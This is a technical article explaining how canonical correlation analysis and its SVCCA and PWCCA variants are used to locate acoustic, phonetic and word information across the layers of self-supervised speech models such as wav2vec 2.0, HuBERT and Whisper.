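# Canonical correlation analysis of speech models: locating acoustic and linguistic content by layer, and the limits of linear measures

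## Speech models, their layers and the idea of probing them

A pretrained speech model is a neural network that turns recorded speech into a sequence of vectors. Its developers train it once on a large body of audio, usually without transcripts, and other people then use it to build systems for speech recognition, translation or speaker identification. In the last few years, these vectors have largely replaced the hand-designed descriptions of sound that speech engineers had used for decades. The network has a dozen or more layers, each of which outputs its own sequence of vectors, and no one specifies in advance what information each layer should encode.

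Canonical correlation analysis (CCA) is one way to study what a speech model's layers encode. It measures how closely two sets of vectors agree after each has passed through a linear map chosen to maximize their correlation. Since 2021, researchers have used it to compare a layer's output with known properties of the same stretch of audio, such as its spectrum, the speech sound in it, or the word it belongs to.

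### One second of audio

*wav2vec 2.0* (Baevski, Zhou and colleagues, 2020) described the design that most later models copy. The model receives speech as a waveform with 16,000 samples per second, which first passes through seven convolutional layers. Each layer slides a short filter along its input and computes one output vector at each stop. The distance between stops is the layer's stride. The strides are 5, 2, 2, 2, 2, 2 and 2, which multiply to 320, so the last layer outputs one vector for every 320 samples, or 20 milliseconds. Each of these time steps is called a frame. Each vector depends on a window of 400 samples, or 25 milliseconds, so a one-second recording yields 49 frames, because the fiftieth window would run past the end.

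Up to this point, a frame's vector reflects only its own 25 milliseconds. Each of the transformer layers that follow has a self-attention step, which adds a weighted mixture of information from all the other frames to every frame's vector. The Base version of wav2vec 2.0 has 12 transformer layers that output 768 numbers per frame, and the Large version has 24 layers that output 1,024. The number of frames stays at 49 throughout. The vector a layer outputs for a stretch of speech is that layer's representation of it. Analysts usually call the output of the convolutional stack "layer 0" or the local features.

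The twentieth vector in layer 9 nominally belongs to the same 20 milliseconds as the twentieth vector in layer 0, but it may carry information from anywhere in the recording. *Layer-wise Analysis of a Self-supervised Speech Representation Model* (Pasad, Chou and Livescu, 2021) was the first study to apply CCA across the layers of such a model. Pasad and colleagues note that a property can become stronger in a frame from one layer to the next because context flows into the frame. It can also become weaker because the network has spread the information over other frames, so a low score for a frame does not mean that the network has discarded the information.

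Some models start from mel filter bank features instead of the waveform. To compute these standard, hand-designed features, one cuts the signal into short overlapping windows and measures each window's energy in typically 80 frequency bands. The bands are narrow at low frequencies and wide at high ones, roughly as in human hearing. Whisper, a speech recogniser from OpenAI, computes the features on 25-millisecond windows every 10 milliseconds. Two convolutional layers then halve the rate, so Whisper also produces one frame every 20 milliseconds.

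### What each model learns to predict

Most of these networks are self-supervised, meaning their training labels come from the audio itself. Mohamed, Lee and colleagues (2022), in *Self-Supervised Speech Representation Learning*, explain why this is harder for speech than for text. A text model can learn by guessing hidden words from a fixed vocabulary. Speech is a long continuous signal with no vocabulary or marked boundaries, so the designer has to invent something for the network to predict. The model families differ mainly in what the network predicts.

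In wav2vec 2.0, training hides about 49% of the frames before they reach the transformer, in spans that average 299 milliseconds. For each hidden frame the network has to pick the true target out of a line-up with 100 distractors, all of them from other hidden frames of the same utterance. The target $q_t$ is a quantized version of the layer-0 vector: the network picks one entry from each of two learned codebooks of 320 entries and combines them. If $c_t$ is the transformer's output at the hidden frame, the loss is

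$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \frac{\exp(\mathrm{sim}(c_t, q_t)/\kappa)}{\sum_{\tilde{q}} \exp(\mathrm{sim}(c_t, \tilde{q})/\kappa)}$$

where sim is the cosine similarity, the sum runs over the true target and the distractors, and $\kappa$ is a constant of 0.1. (A further term encourages the network to use all the codebook entries.) The target is local, since it derives from 25 milliseconds of sound.

In *HuBERT*, Hsu, Bolte and colleagues (2021) used classification instead of having the network pick the right answer from a set of candidates. They first sorted frames into 100 clusters with k-means, using 39 numbers per frame from an older feature set related to the mel features, and trained a network to predict the cluster number of each hidden frame. Then they clustered the output of that network's sixth transformer layer into 500 groups and trained a second network on those labels. The clusters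 do not have to match speech sounds well, because the method depends more on their consistency. *WavLM* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2021) keeps this task but mixes noise or a second speaker into part of the utterance during training, and the network still has to predict the labels of the original speech.

data2vec does without clusters. In the version that Baevski, Hsu and colleagues (2022), in *data2vec*, proposed, a "student" network receives audio with hidden spans, while a "teacher", whose weights are a slowly moving average of the student's, receives the whole recording. The student learns to match the average of the teacher's top eight layers at the hidden frames. Because those layers have already mixed in context, the target itself carries information from the entire utterance.

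Unlike the other models, Whisper is trained using human-made text. In *Robust Speech Recognition via Large-Scale Weak Supervision*, Radford, Kim and colleagues (2022) collected 680,000 hours of audio with transcripts from the internet and trained an encoder and a decoder together. The encoder, which is the part layer-wise studies examine, turns audio into vectors, and the decoder writes out the transcript or an English translation.

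| Model | First published | Source of the training target | Transformer layers | Numbers per frame | Hours of training audio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| wav2vec 2.0 | June 2020 | layer 0 | 12 or 24 | 768 or 1,024 | 960 or 53,000 |
| HuBERT | June 2021 | clusters from a middle layer | 12, 24 or 48 | 768 to 1,280 | 960 or 60,000 |
| WavLM | October 2021 | clusters from a middle layer of HuBERT | 12 or 24 | 768 or 1,024 | 960 or 94,000 |
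| data2vec | February 2022 | average of the teacher's top layers | 12 or 24 | 768 or 1,024 | 960 or 60,000 |
| Whisper | December 2022 | written transcripts | 4 to 32 (encoder) | 384 to 1,280 | 680,000 |

Most of these families are still in use in 2026, though the balance has shifted towards Whisper. Dinkel, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *The Interspeech 2026 Audio Encoder Capability Challenge for Large Audio Language Models*, observe that most leading audio language models (language models that accept sound as input) depend on a small set of encoders, mainly Whisper-based. In their competition, eight of the nineteen teams whose methods they list used Whisper, and a few used WavLM or a multilingual HuBERT. The three best teams on classification tasks instead used encoders that had been trained together with a language model, taken from Qwen2-Audio, Audio Flamingo 3 and Step-Audio 2.

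Other systems still use the older training methods, at larger scale or in combination. *Omnilingual ASR*, Meta's recogniser for more than 1,600 languages, uses a wav2vec 2.0 encoder trained on 4.3 million hours of speech. The encoder in *Spark-Audio 1.0 Technical Report* (2026) has Whisper's architecture, but it is trained first by masked prediction on up to 13 million unlabelled hours and then on transcripts. *Developing a Speech Language Model for Basque* (2026) starts from a HuBERT trained on 147 languages, and *GSLM2* (2026) uses newer encoders named SpidR alongside the original HuBERT Base. *SpeechLLM Meets Federated Learning for End-to-End ASR* (2026) compares WavLM-Large and Whisper as encoders, and *Federated Multilingual Speech-LLMs* (2026) also uses both.

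Speech encoders have changed little in outward form. The encoder in *FBK's Long-form SpeechLLMs for IWSLT 2026 Instruction Following* (2026), for example, takes 80 mel features and outputs 1,024 numbers per frame, 50 frames a second, from each of 24 layers, so the same analysis would run on it unchanged. But the published CCA evidence is mostly about models from 2020–2022. The largest collection, in Pasad's *What do Speech Foundation Models Learn?* (2025), covers fifteen models but none of the encoders behind the three best challenge entries.

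### Why ask what a layer contains

Researchers usually judge a speech model by building a task system on it and counting the errors. Pasad points out that this reveals little about the model itself. In one survey, the record-holding systems for speech recognition, intent classification, speaker verification and speaker identification came from four research groups that used different pretrained models and adapted them in different ways. Each model may suit its task especially well, but we cannot establish that from the four scores, or tell from them where in the network the useful information is.

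Anyone who uses a speech model with its weights frozen has to choose which layer to read from, and the last one is often a poor choice. Chen and colleagues cite earlier benchmark results in which the top layers helped speech recognition and the bottom layers helped speaker verification. A common workaround is to learn a weighted sum of all the layers for each task. The alternative is to train a separate recogniser on each of 24 layers and compare the results, but this takes a lot of compute. A score that is quick to calculate for each layer would at least shorten the list of candidates. HuBERT's designers faced the same decision during training, when they had to pick a layer to cluster.

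Layer-wise scores also allow a fairly well-controlled comparison of training methods. wav2vec 2.0 Base and HuBERT Base have the same convolutional stack and the same number and width of transformer layers, and both were trained on the same 960 hours of audiobook recordings. If phonetic information peaks at different depths in the two models, the training objective is the most likely cause. *Comparative Layer-wise Analysis of Self-supervised Speech Models* (Pasad, Shi and Livescu, 2022) extended this reasoning to eleven models.

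### Phones, pooling and probes

Testing whether a layer holds phonetic information requires speech with known phones. A phone is a single speech sound, such as the vowel in "day". In the 2021 study, Pasad and colleagues ran transcribed recordings through a forced aligner, a program that finds when each word and phone begins and ends. A word of 300 milliseconds covers about 15 frames, so it has about 15 vectors in each layer. They averaged these into one vector, a step known as pooling. For phones, they averaged only the frames in the middle third of the segment, because the edges of a speech sound blend into its neighbours.

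The property must also be in numerical form. Some properties already are, such as the 80 mel filter bank features of a frame. Analysts convert a label like "the vowel in *day*" into a one-hot vector. With 39 phones, this is a list of 39 numbers, with a 1 in the position for the right phone and a 0 in every other position.

The most familiar way to relate a layer's representations to a property is a linear probe, a linear classifier or regression trained to predict the property from the frozen representations. A phone probe gives each phone $j$ the score $w_j^\top x + b_j$, where $x$ is the pooled vector, and predicts the phone with the highest score. With 39 phones and a 768-dimensional vector, the probe has 29,991 parameters, which are learned by gradient descent on labelled examples. Its accuracy on held-out examples then serves as the measure of what the layer holds. The method is still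 in use, and *Layer-wise Probing of wav2vec 2.0 and Whisper for Consonant Cluster Reduction* (2026) applies it to every layer of wav2vec 2.0 Base and Whisper Small to find where the networks encode simplified consonant clusters (such as "tes" for "test") in African American English.

Pasad and colleagues wanted to avoid trained classifiers because of the overhead of training them and the unclear influence of design decisions. Even a linear probe requires a learning rate and a stopping rule, and a probe with hidden layers requires many more choices. A powerful probe may also compute the property itself from simpler information in the layer, in which case its accuracy reflects the probe as much as the layer. CCA has a closed-form solution, which gives the best projections directly from the data without gradient training. Apart from two small constants that keep the calculation stable, there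 is little to tune.

CCA also works with more kinds of data than a classifier, which needs classes. CCA accepts one-hot labels, the mel features of a frame, or a 128-number vector that describes how a word sounds, and it reports all of them on a scale from 0 to 1.

CCA is much simpler than a deep probe, but its advantages over a linear probe are smaller. Pasad describes linear classification as straightforward too, and linear regression can handle continuous properties. CCA also fits its projections to the data, as a probe fits its weights, so it can overfit for the same reason.

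CCA came to self-supervised speech models from related work. Elena Voita and colleagues had used it to follow how representations change through the layers of text models. *Insights on Neural Representations for End-to-End Speech Recognition* (Ollerenshaw, Jalal and Hain, 2021) applied a variant to supervised speech recognisers, comparing layers as training went on. For self-supervised speech models, Pasad and colleagues added comparisons between the layers and something from outside the network, such as mel features or word vectors.

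## How canonical correlation analysis turns two sets of vectors into a score

To compare a layer with a property such as phone identity, an analyst pairs the layer's pooled vector $x$ for each spoken phone, perhaps 768 numbers, with the phone's one-hot label $y$ of 39 numbers. Statisticians call the two sets of vectors views. Correlating every number in $x$ with every number in $y$ would give 29,952 correlations, many of them redundant because the numbers within a view also correlate with one another. CCA reduces these to at most 39 correlations, and a further step reduces those to one score.

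Hotelling (1936), in *Relations Between Two Sets of Variates*, introduced the method for problems in psychology and economics. One example used 140 seventh-grade children's scores on tests of reading speed, reading power, arithmetic speed and arithmetic power. The highest correlation between any reading test and any arithmetic test was 0.24. Hotelling then weighted the scores so that the sum of the reading scores and the sum of the arithmetic scores correlated as strongly as possible, which raised the correlation to 0.39. In both sums, speed and power have weights of opposite sign. Roughly, children who read fast for their level of reading power also tended to calculate fast for their level of arithmetic power, a pattern that cannot be seen in any single correlation. A second pair of sums, uncorrelated with the first, had a correlation of only 0.07, below its standard error of 0.085, so Hotelling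 concluded that the data gave evidence of only one common mental factor.

### Centring, whitening and singular values

Suppose there are $n$ pairs $(x_i, y_i)$. The first step is to centre both views, which means subtracting the average vector of each view from all its members. The next is to form three covariance matrices:

$$C_{xx} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_i x_i x_i^\top, \qquad C_{yy} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_i y_i y_i^\top, \qquad C_{xy} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_i x_i y_i^\top$$

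$C_{xx}$ and $C_{yy}$ record how the numbers within each view vary together, and $C_{xy}$ records how the two views vary together. A projection is a weighted sum of the numbers in a vector, $a^\top x$ or $b^\top y$. CCA looks for the weights $a$ and $b$ that maximize the correlation between the two projections:

$$\rho = \frac{a^\top C_{xy}\, b}{\sqrt{a^\top C_{xx}\, a}\,\sqrt{b^\top C_{yy}\, b}}$$

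The denominator makes this awkward to solve directly, and whitening removes it. To whiten a view, one multiplies its vectors by the inverse square root of its covariance matrix, so that $\tilde{x} = C_{xx}^{-1/2} x$ and $\tilde{y} = C_{yy}^{-1/2} y$. The numbers in a whitened vector no longer correlate with one another, and each has a variance of 1. Any projection onto a vector of length 1 then has a variance of 1 too, so the correlation between two such projections is just $u^\top M v$, where $M$ is the covariance between the whitened views:

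$$M = C_{xx}^{-1/2}\, C_{xy}\, C_{yy}^{-1/2} = U \Lambda V^\top$$

The right-hand side is the singular value decomposition of $M$, which any numerical library can compute. Its largest singular value is the highest value that $u^\top M v$ can take for vectors of length 1, so it is the first canonical correlation, $\rho_1$. Each later singular value is the highest correlation possible between projections that are uncorrelated with the earlier ones in the same view. There are as many canonical correlations as the smaller view has dimensions. Undoing the whitening gives the weights for the original numbers, $a_i = C_{xx}^{-1/2} u_i$.

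Morcos, Raghu and Bengio (2018), in *Insights on representational similarity in neural networks with canonical correlation*, present the calculation in this form. *A Tutorial on Canonical Correlation Methods* (2017) traces the use of singular values to a 1957 paper by Healy. Hotelling had solved an eigenvalue problem, and Pasad also states the solution that way:

$$C_{xx}^{-1} C_{xy}\, C_{yy}^{-1} C_{yx}\, a = \rho^2 a, \qquad b = \frac{1}{\rho}\, C_{yy}^{-1} C_{yx}\, a$$

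where $C_{yx}$ is the transpose of $C_{xy}$. The two routes agree because the eigenvalues of $MM^\top$ are the squares of the singular values of $M$, and $MM^\top$ turns into the matrix on the left once one switches from whitened to original coordinates.

Hotelling also gave a geometric reading. The $n$ values of one feature are the coordinates of a point in $n$-dimensional space, and the weighted sums of all the features in a view fill out a flat subspace of it. The canonical correlations are the cosines of the angles between the two subspaces. If one of them is 1, the subspaces have a line in common. (A view with as many dimensions as there are examples fills the whole space, and then matches anything perfectly.)

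### A loud feature and a faint one

Consider a layer with only two features. One depends on the speaker and has a variance of 100. The other is a phone cue with a variance of 1, and it is independent of the speaker feature. The property $y$ is a single number with a variance of 1, which correlates 0.9 with the cue and 0 with the speaker feature. Then

$$C_{xx} = \begin{pmatrix} 100 & 0 \\ 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad C_{xy} = \begin{pmatrix} 0 \\ 0.9 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad C_{yy} = 1$$

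Whitening divides the speaker feature by 10 and leaves the cue unchanged, so $M$ is the column $(0, 0.9)$, whose only singular value is 0.9. If the cue is made ten times smaller, its variance falls to 0.01 and its covariance with $y$ falls to 0.09, but whitening then multiplies the cue by 10, and $M$ is again $(0, 0.9)$. The canonical correlation stays at 0.9 however small the cue is.

The cue accounts for about 1% of the layer's variance in the first case and about 0.01% in the second. CCA measures how well a linear map can recover the property and ignores how much of the layer's variance the property takes up. That seems right for locating phonetic information, because later layers can amplify a faint cue. But the 0.9 doesn't mean that this layer is mostly about phones. Centered kernel alignment (CKA), which compares the pairwise similarities among examples, gives a score below 0.01 on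 the same data.

The correlation also does not identify what the two views share. If the cue were loudness, it could still correlate with a phone label, since vowels tend to be louder than consonants. As Karakasis and Saad (2026) explain in *From Common Information to Canonical Correlation Analysis and Beyond*, a large canonical correlation establishes that some linear combination of one view agrees with some linear combination of the other, but naming the common factor requires an assumption about how the data arose. Bach and Jordan (2005), for example, assumed that each view is a linear function of the same hidden vector plus Gaussian noise. The canonical directions then give the maximum-likelihood estimate of this model.

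### The small constants on the diagonal

Whitening requires inverting each covariance matrix, which is unstable if some direction in a view has almost no variance and impossible if it has none. One-hot labels always have a direction with no variance. The 39 numbers in a label add up to 1, so after centring they add up to 0, and one of them is redundant. *Fisher’s criterion in LDA*, a worked example from the fastcan software library, drops one label column for this reason. Pasad's formulation uses a more general remedy, adding a small constant $\epsilon_x$ to the diagonal of $C_{xx}$ and another, $\epsilon_y$, to the diagonal of $C_{yy}$, which makes both matrices safe to invert.

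The constants slightly change what CCA computes. Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019), in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*, point out that the singular values of the regularized problem are no longer correlations, and that they shrink towards zero as the constants grow. In the two-feature layer, if the cue has variance $s^2$ and only the layer's matrix has a constant, the singular value becomes

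$$\frac{0.9\, s}{\sqrt{s^2 + \epsilon_x}}$$

With $\epsilon_x = 0.0001$, the singular value stays very close to 0.9 when the cue has a variance of 1, but drops to 0.64 when the variance is 0.0001. Pasad's formula avoids this shrinkage because it takes the correlation between the projections, which is still 0.9 here. In a layer with hundreds of correlated features, however, the constants can also affect which directions the calculation selects. Kornblith and colleagues argue that regularization can improve how well the projections work on new examples, but makes it less clear what "similarity" means. CCA therefore ignores variance exactly only without the constants, and adding them can make it miss a cue with low enough variance.

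### Three ways to combine the correlations

A layer of 768 numbers and a phone label of 39 give 39 canonical correlations, and a layer-wise curve needs one number per layer. The simplest choice is the plain mean,

$$\mathrm{CCA}(X, Y) = \frac{1}{d}\sum_{i=1}^{d} \rho_i$$

where $d$ is the number of dimensions of the smaller view. If there were three correlations, 0.95, 0.60 and 0.10, the mean would be 0.55. With full one-hot labels one of the correlations is always zero because of the redundant column, so the mean over 39 phones cannot exceed 38/39, or about 0.97. Another option is to report only the highest correlation, but a layer that separated vowels from consonants perfectly and encoded nothing else about phones would then score 1.

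The plain mean gives every direction the same weight, including directions that contain only noise. Singular-vector CCA (SVCCA; Raghu, Gilmer and colleagues, 2017) is one of two variants that try to correct this. It first applies a singular value decomposition to each view separately and keeps just enough of the highest-variance directions to explain 99% of the variance. It then runs CCA on these directions and takes the plain mean. Raghu and colleagues had found that many low-variance directions in image networks were mostly noise. In one fully connected layer with 512 neurons, the top 25 SVCCA directions gave nearly the same classification accuracy as the whole layer.

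They also constructed two cases that plain CCA cannot distinguish. View A has 50 dimensions, while views B and C each have 200, of which 50 match A perfectly. The other 150 dimensions are noise in B but contain other useful information in C. CCA returns 50 correlations of 1 for both A and B and A and C, although A captures all the useful information in B and only a quarter of that in C. If the noise in B has low variance, the first step of SVCCA removes it, which makes the two cases distinguishable.

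SVCCA can discard speech content that has low variance. In the two-feature layer, the speaker feature alone explains 100/101 of the variance, or 99.01%. At the usual 99% threshold, SVCCA discards the phone cue as noise, and the score falls from 0.9 to 0. The result also depends on how one computes the 99%. Pasad's formula adds up variances, while the one in the appendix by Raghu and colleagues adds up singular values, which are proportional to standard deviations. With singular values, the speaker feature explains only 10/11 of the total, or 91%, so SVCCA keeps the phone cue.

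Projection-weighted CCA (PWCCA), which Morcos and colleagues proposed a year later, keeps all the directions and replaces the plain mean with a weighted one. Let $z_j$ be the list of $n$ values that feature $j$ takes over the examples, and let $h_i$ be the list of values of the $i$-th canonical projection, scaled to length 1. Then

$$\tilde{\alpha}_i = \sum_j |\langle h_i, z_j \rangle|, \qquad \alpha_i = \frac{\tilde{\alpha}_i}{\sum_k \tilde{\alpha}_k}, \qquad \mathrm{PWCCA}(X, Y) = \sum_i \alpha_i \rho_i$$

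A projection gets a large weight if it overlaps strongly with many of the original features. If the correlations are 0.95, 0.60 and 0.10 and their weights are 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, the score is $0.665 + 0.12 + 0.01 = 0.795$, compared with a plain mean of 0.55.

Morcos and colleagues introduced the weights because of what they found when they compared a layer at many points during training with the same layer at the end. Many of the canonical correlations were still changing long after the network's performance had settled, so the directions behind them were probably unnecessary for the task. The 100 directions that had stabilized early remained stable for the rest of training, while the 100 that had stabilized least kept drifting. A plain mean over all the correlations would therefore understate how similar two networks are in the directions that matter. In a synthetic test with known amounts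 of shared signal and unshared noise, the plain mean dropped sharply as the share of noise dimensions rose, SVCCA did somewhat better, and PWCCA hardly changed.

This is good evidence that some directions matter less than others, but weaker evidence that the weights correctly identify which ones. Morcos and colleagues hypothesize that directions accounting for more of a layer's output are more important to it, and in the two-feature layer the dominant direction encodes the speaker.

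### Which view sets the weights

PWCCA takes its weights from only one of the two views, so exchanging the views can change the score. We can show this by adding a second property to the two-feature example. This property has a variance of 1 and correlates 0.2 with the speaker feature and 0 with everything else. There are then two canonical correlations, 0.9 for the cue and 0.2 for the speaker feature, and their plain mean is 0.55. If the weights come from the layer, they are proportional to the features' standard deviations, 1 and 10, and PWCCA is $(0.9 \times 1 + 0.2 \times 10)/11$, or 0.26. If they come from the properties, which have equal variances, the weights are equal and PWCCA is 0.55.

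Pasad notes that the original implementation computes the weights from the view with fewer dimensions. For a 768-dimensional layer and 39 phone labels, that is the label view. The weights then reflect how much of the variation in the labels each direction accounts for, which partly depends on how common each phone is in the recordings. The argument by Morcos and colleagues concerned two layers, where the weights pick out the directions that dominate a layer. Extending it to labels would take further work. A PWCCA score for phones is a different kind of average from one between two layers, though this does not make it wrong.

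With no consensus on the best variant, Pasad chose PWCCA for the speech analyses because it offers some protection against noise directions without the two variance thresholds that SVCCA requires.

### Why ignoring linear maps seemed right

CCA finds the same correlations if we replace every vector $x$ in a view with $Ax + c$, where $A$ is any invertible matrix and $c$ any constant vector. Centring removes $c$, and every original projection is still available, with weights $(A^{-1})^\top a$ in place of $a$, so CCA searches the same set of projections. For Hotelling, this invariance was the point of the method. If a study records people's height to the shoulder and the distance from there to the top of the head, replacing the second measurement with total height should not change the relation between body size and anything else. Hotelling proved that any quantity that has this property and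 can be computed from the covariances is a function of the canonical correlations.

Raghu and colleagues considered the same property desirable for neural networks. A layer typically multiplies its input by a weight matrix $W$. If the input is multiplied by an invertible matrix $A$ and $W$ is replaced with $WA^{-1}$, the output stays the same, so two networks can compute the same function with intermediate vectors that look nothing alike. Separately trained networks do differ in this way. Neuron 12 in one has no particular counterpart in the other, and the two layers may not even have the same width. CCA can compare the layers without first matching their neurons.

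Kornblith and colleagues accept that the network's output does not change but dispute the conclusion. Training is sensitive to scale, because gradient descent makes the fastest progress along directions of high variance. Image networks that start from different random weights also end up with similar high-variance directions, which would be unlikely if scale were arbitrary. A measure that ignores scale gives the same score to a pair of networks that agree only in their highest-variance directions as to a pair that agree only in their lowest-variance ones.

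Their objection is strongest when we ask whether two networks have learned the same thing. It is weaker when we ask whether a linear map can recover phones from layer 9, because the answer does not depend on how large the relevant numbers are. In both cases, CCA cannot measure how prominent the information is.

Of the three scores, only the plain mean has the full invariance. Klabunde, Schumacher and colleagues (2023), in *Similarity of Neural Network Models*, list SVCCA as invariant only to rotations, uniform rescaling and shifts, because stretching one direction can change which directions pass the 99% threshold. Sources disagree about PWCCA. Pasad includes it among the measures that a rotation leaves unchanged, while Kornblith and colleagues do not, and the formula supports Kornblith and colleagues. Each weight is a sum of absolute values, which depends on the axes. For example, a projection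 that overlaps with a single feature by 1 has a sum of 1, but after a 45-degree rotation it overlaps with two features by 0.71 each, and the sum becomes 1.41. This affects only the view that supplies the weights, so if that is the label view, rotating or stretching the layer still leaves the score unchanged.

### The same directions as a linear classifier

CCA is closely related to the linear probes that Pasad and colleagues wanted to avoid. If $y$ is a single number, the only canonical correlation is the highest correlation between $y$ and any weighted sum of the layer's numbers. This is the multiple correlation of an ordinary least-squares regression, as Hotelling noted. Its square is the share of the variance in $y$ that the regression explains, which is 81% in the two-feature example. For larger views, Kornblith and colleagues show that squaring both the overlaps and the correlations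 in the PWCCA formula gives the share of variance that a linear regression explains when it uses the other view to predict the view that supplies the weights.

With one-hot labels, CCA finds the directions of linear discriminant analysis (LDA), a classical method that looks for projections in which the classes lie far apart relative to their internal spread. Stuetzle (1993), in *Connections between Canonical Correlation Analysis, Linear Discriminant Analysis, and Optimal Scaling*, gives a short proof. A projection of a one-hot vector just assigns one number to each phone. For any fixed projection $a$ of the layer, the best number for a phone is the average of $a^\top x$ over all examples of that phone. Substituting these averages into the correlation gives

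$$\rho^2 = \frac{a^\top B\, a}{a^\top (B + W)\, a} = \frac{F}{1 + F}, \qquad F = \frac{a^\top B\, a}{a^\top W\, a}$$

$W$ is now the scatter of the examples around their own phone's average, not a weight matrix, and $B$ is the scatter of those averages around the overall mean. LDA maximizes the ratio $F$, and since $\rho^2$ rises whenever $F$ rises, the same $a$ maximizes both. *Canonical Correlation Forests* (2015), which uses CCA to build decision trees, relies on both equivalences to handle classification and regression with one procedure.

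A CCA score for phones and the accuracy of a linear phone probe therefore depend on much the same information, but they are on different scales. If two phones are equally common and their projected values follow bell curves of equal width, the canonical correlation and the accuracy of the best dividing point for each value of $F$ are as follows.

| Between-class scatter relative to within-class scatter ($F$) | Canonical correlation | Classification accuracy |
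|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.45 | 69% |
| 1 | 0.71 | 84% |
| 4 | 0.89 | 98% |
| 16 | 0.97 | above 99.9% |

Even a correlation as low as 0.45 corresponds to an accuracy well above the 50% that guessing would achieve. When accuracy is high, the correlation keeps rising after the classifier has almost no errors left. With 39 phones, correlation and accuracy are less closely related, because the CCA score averages over many directions while accuracy depends on how those directions combine. Two layers can have similar probe accuracies and clearly different CCA scores, or the reverse, without either measurement being wrong.

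## Where acoustic, phonetic and word content appears across layers

Most published CCA curves for speech models come from Ankita Pasad, Karen Livescu and their collaborators at the Toyota Technological Institute at Chicago. Between 2021 and 2025, they applied much the same procedure to a growing list of models from 2020–2022. Other groups have since used that procedure, or ordinary probes, on newer networks. The general order has held up well, with acoustic detail strongest in the early layers and phones and words further up. The exact layers vary more, depending on both the model and the method of measurement.

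### The measuring procedure

The recordings come from LibriSpeech, a corpus of read audiobooks. Pasad and colleagues pass each whole utterance through a frozen model and then cut out the segments they need, so a word's vectors can carry information from the rest of the sentence. They use the Montreal Forced Aligner to get the boundaries for pooling. The central third of an 80-millisecond phone is only one or two frames.

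In the fullest version of the procedure, Pasad compares these vectors with six external views:

| External view | Unit of speech | Numbers per vector |
|---|---|---|
| Mel filter bank features | frame | 80 |
| Phone identity (one-hot) | phone | 39 |
| Word identity (one-hot) | word | 500 |
| Pronunciation embedding | word | 128 |
| Part-of-speech attributes | word | 45 |
| Word-sense attributes | word | 41 |

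A pronunciation embedding is a vector for a written word, trained to be close to the vectors of recordings of that word and far from those of other words. Words that sound alike therefore end up close together even if their spellings differ. The part-of-speech vector records how often a word has each of 45 tags in the Penn Treebank, a hand-tagged corpus of news text. "Fall", for example, is a common noun 49% of the time and a base-form verb 43% of the time. The word-sense vector records how often a word falls into each of 26 noun categories and 15 verb categories in SemCor, a corpus with hand-labelled word senses. "Family" has values of 0.96 for "group" and 0.04 for "act", which puts it close to "government" and "platoon", whereas in ordinary text embeddings it is close to words like "husband" and "mother".

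The part-of-speech and word-sense vectors depend only on the written word, so every spoken "fall" has the same 45 numbers whether the speaker means autumn or an accident. A high score therefore does not show that a layer determines a word's part of speech from context, and if the same words appear in both the fitting and test examples, part of the score may reflect plain word recognition. These two views also need a large vocabulary (314,000 segments of 8,500 words for part of speech, 167,000 segments of 4,000 words for senses), so Pasad took the segments from the training portion of LibriSpeech. The Base versions of wav2vec 2.0, HuBERT and WavLM were trained on those recordings, though without any labels.

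Each sample for phone or word identity has about 7,000 segments, spread roughly evenly over the 39 phones or 500 words, which leaves about 14 examples of each word. Each sample for the mel features has 500 utterances, or about 180,000 frames. The analysts divide each sample into ten parts and use eight to fit the projections, one to choose the two stabilizing constants, and one to compute the score. They repeat this for three different divisions of each of three separate samples and average the nine scores.

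In the first study, from 2021, Pasad and colleagues scored the same examples they had used to fit the projections, which makes correlations come out too high. They also averaged two PWCCA scores, one with the weights from each view. They used held-out scores the following year to compare eleven models, and reported that the trends looked similar under either setup. The positions of the 2021 peaks are therefore more trustworthy than their heights, which aren't comparable with those in the later papers.

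The procedure also includes a baseline network with the same convolutional and transformer layers but random weights. A curve that had the same shape in this network would be a product of the architecture. However, the random network's representations change little from one transformer layer to the next. Their correlation with the mel features varies across the convolutional layers, presumably because stacked convolutions act somewhat like a filter bank, but the values are only about as high as the lowest ones in the trained models.

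### Away from the input and back

Comparing each transformer layer with layer 0, the output of the convolutional stack, gives a layer-wise curve without an external view. In wav2vec 2.0, Pasad and colleagues found that this similarity falls through the lower and middle layers and then rises again, as if the upper layers were reconstructing the input. Elena Voita and colleagues had seen the same pattern in the text model BERT and called the two phases context encoding and reconstruction. The later rise fits wav2vec 2.0's training task, which is to identify the quantized layer-0 vector for each masked frame.

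If that explanation is right, models with other targets should behave differently, and they do. HuBERT and WavLM, whose targets come from a middle transformer layer, return towards the input only weakly. data2vec moves back towards the input, then away again in its deepest layers. Whisper, which learns from transcripts, moves further from its input with every layer, as do most of the models trained on speech together with images or lip movements. One exception is FaST-VGS+, an image-and-speech model that adds a wav2vec 2.0-style loss and shows the wav2vec 2.0 pattern. Pasad found the same fall and rise in XLSR-53, a wav2vec 2.0 model trained on 53 languages.

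The correlation with mel features is highest around the last convolutional layers and the first transformer layers. In the Large versions of wav2vec 2.0, it stays above 0.75 from the fourth convolutional layer to the second transformer layer. The network thus learns to compute features similar to hand-designed mel features from raw waveforms, and Pasad and colleagues suggested using mel features as its input instead. Other groups later replaced the convolutional stack of wav2vec 2.0 and HuBERT with a lighter module on top of filter bank features, and performance stayed comparable. Few other interpretations of the correlation curves have been tested by changing the network.

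### How a frame gains or loses content

Each layer computes its output from the layer below, so its output over the whole recording can't contain any information about the speech that the layer below lacked. The phonetic content of a single frame can still increase with depth, because layers add information from other frames. After a few layers, the vector for a frame in the middle of a vowel may also reflect the neighbouring consonants, the speaker's other vowels and the likely word, all of which help to identify the phone.

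When a score falls, the information may have moved to other frames, which Pasad and colleagues call "de-localization". They did not measure how much of a drop comes from this and how much comes from the network discarding information.

The score can also rise without information from other frames, because CCA measures only what a linear map can recover. If one layer encodes phone identity nonlinearly and the next makes it linearly recoverable, the score rises even though the frame has gained no information. A rising curve could therefore reflect either process, and the same applies to a linear probe.

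### Phones and words

The table gives the positions of the peaks, from the 2021 study for wav2vec 2.0 and mostly from Pasad's thesis for the other models.

| Model | Phone identity | Word identity | Word meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| wav2vec 2.0 Base | layers 6–7 | similar to phones | layers 7–8 |
| wav2vec 2.0 Large (60,000 hours) | layers 11 and 18–19 | layers 12–18 | layers 14–16, or layer 11 on a later measure |
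| HuBERT and WavLM | last layers | upper layers | layer 19 in the Large versions |
| data2vec | two peaks | two peaks, slightly deeper | deeper than in wav2vec 2.0 |
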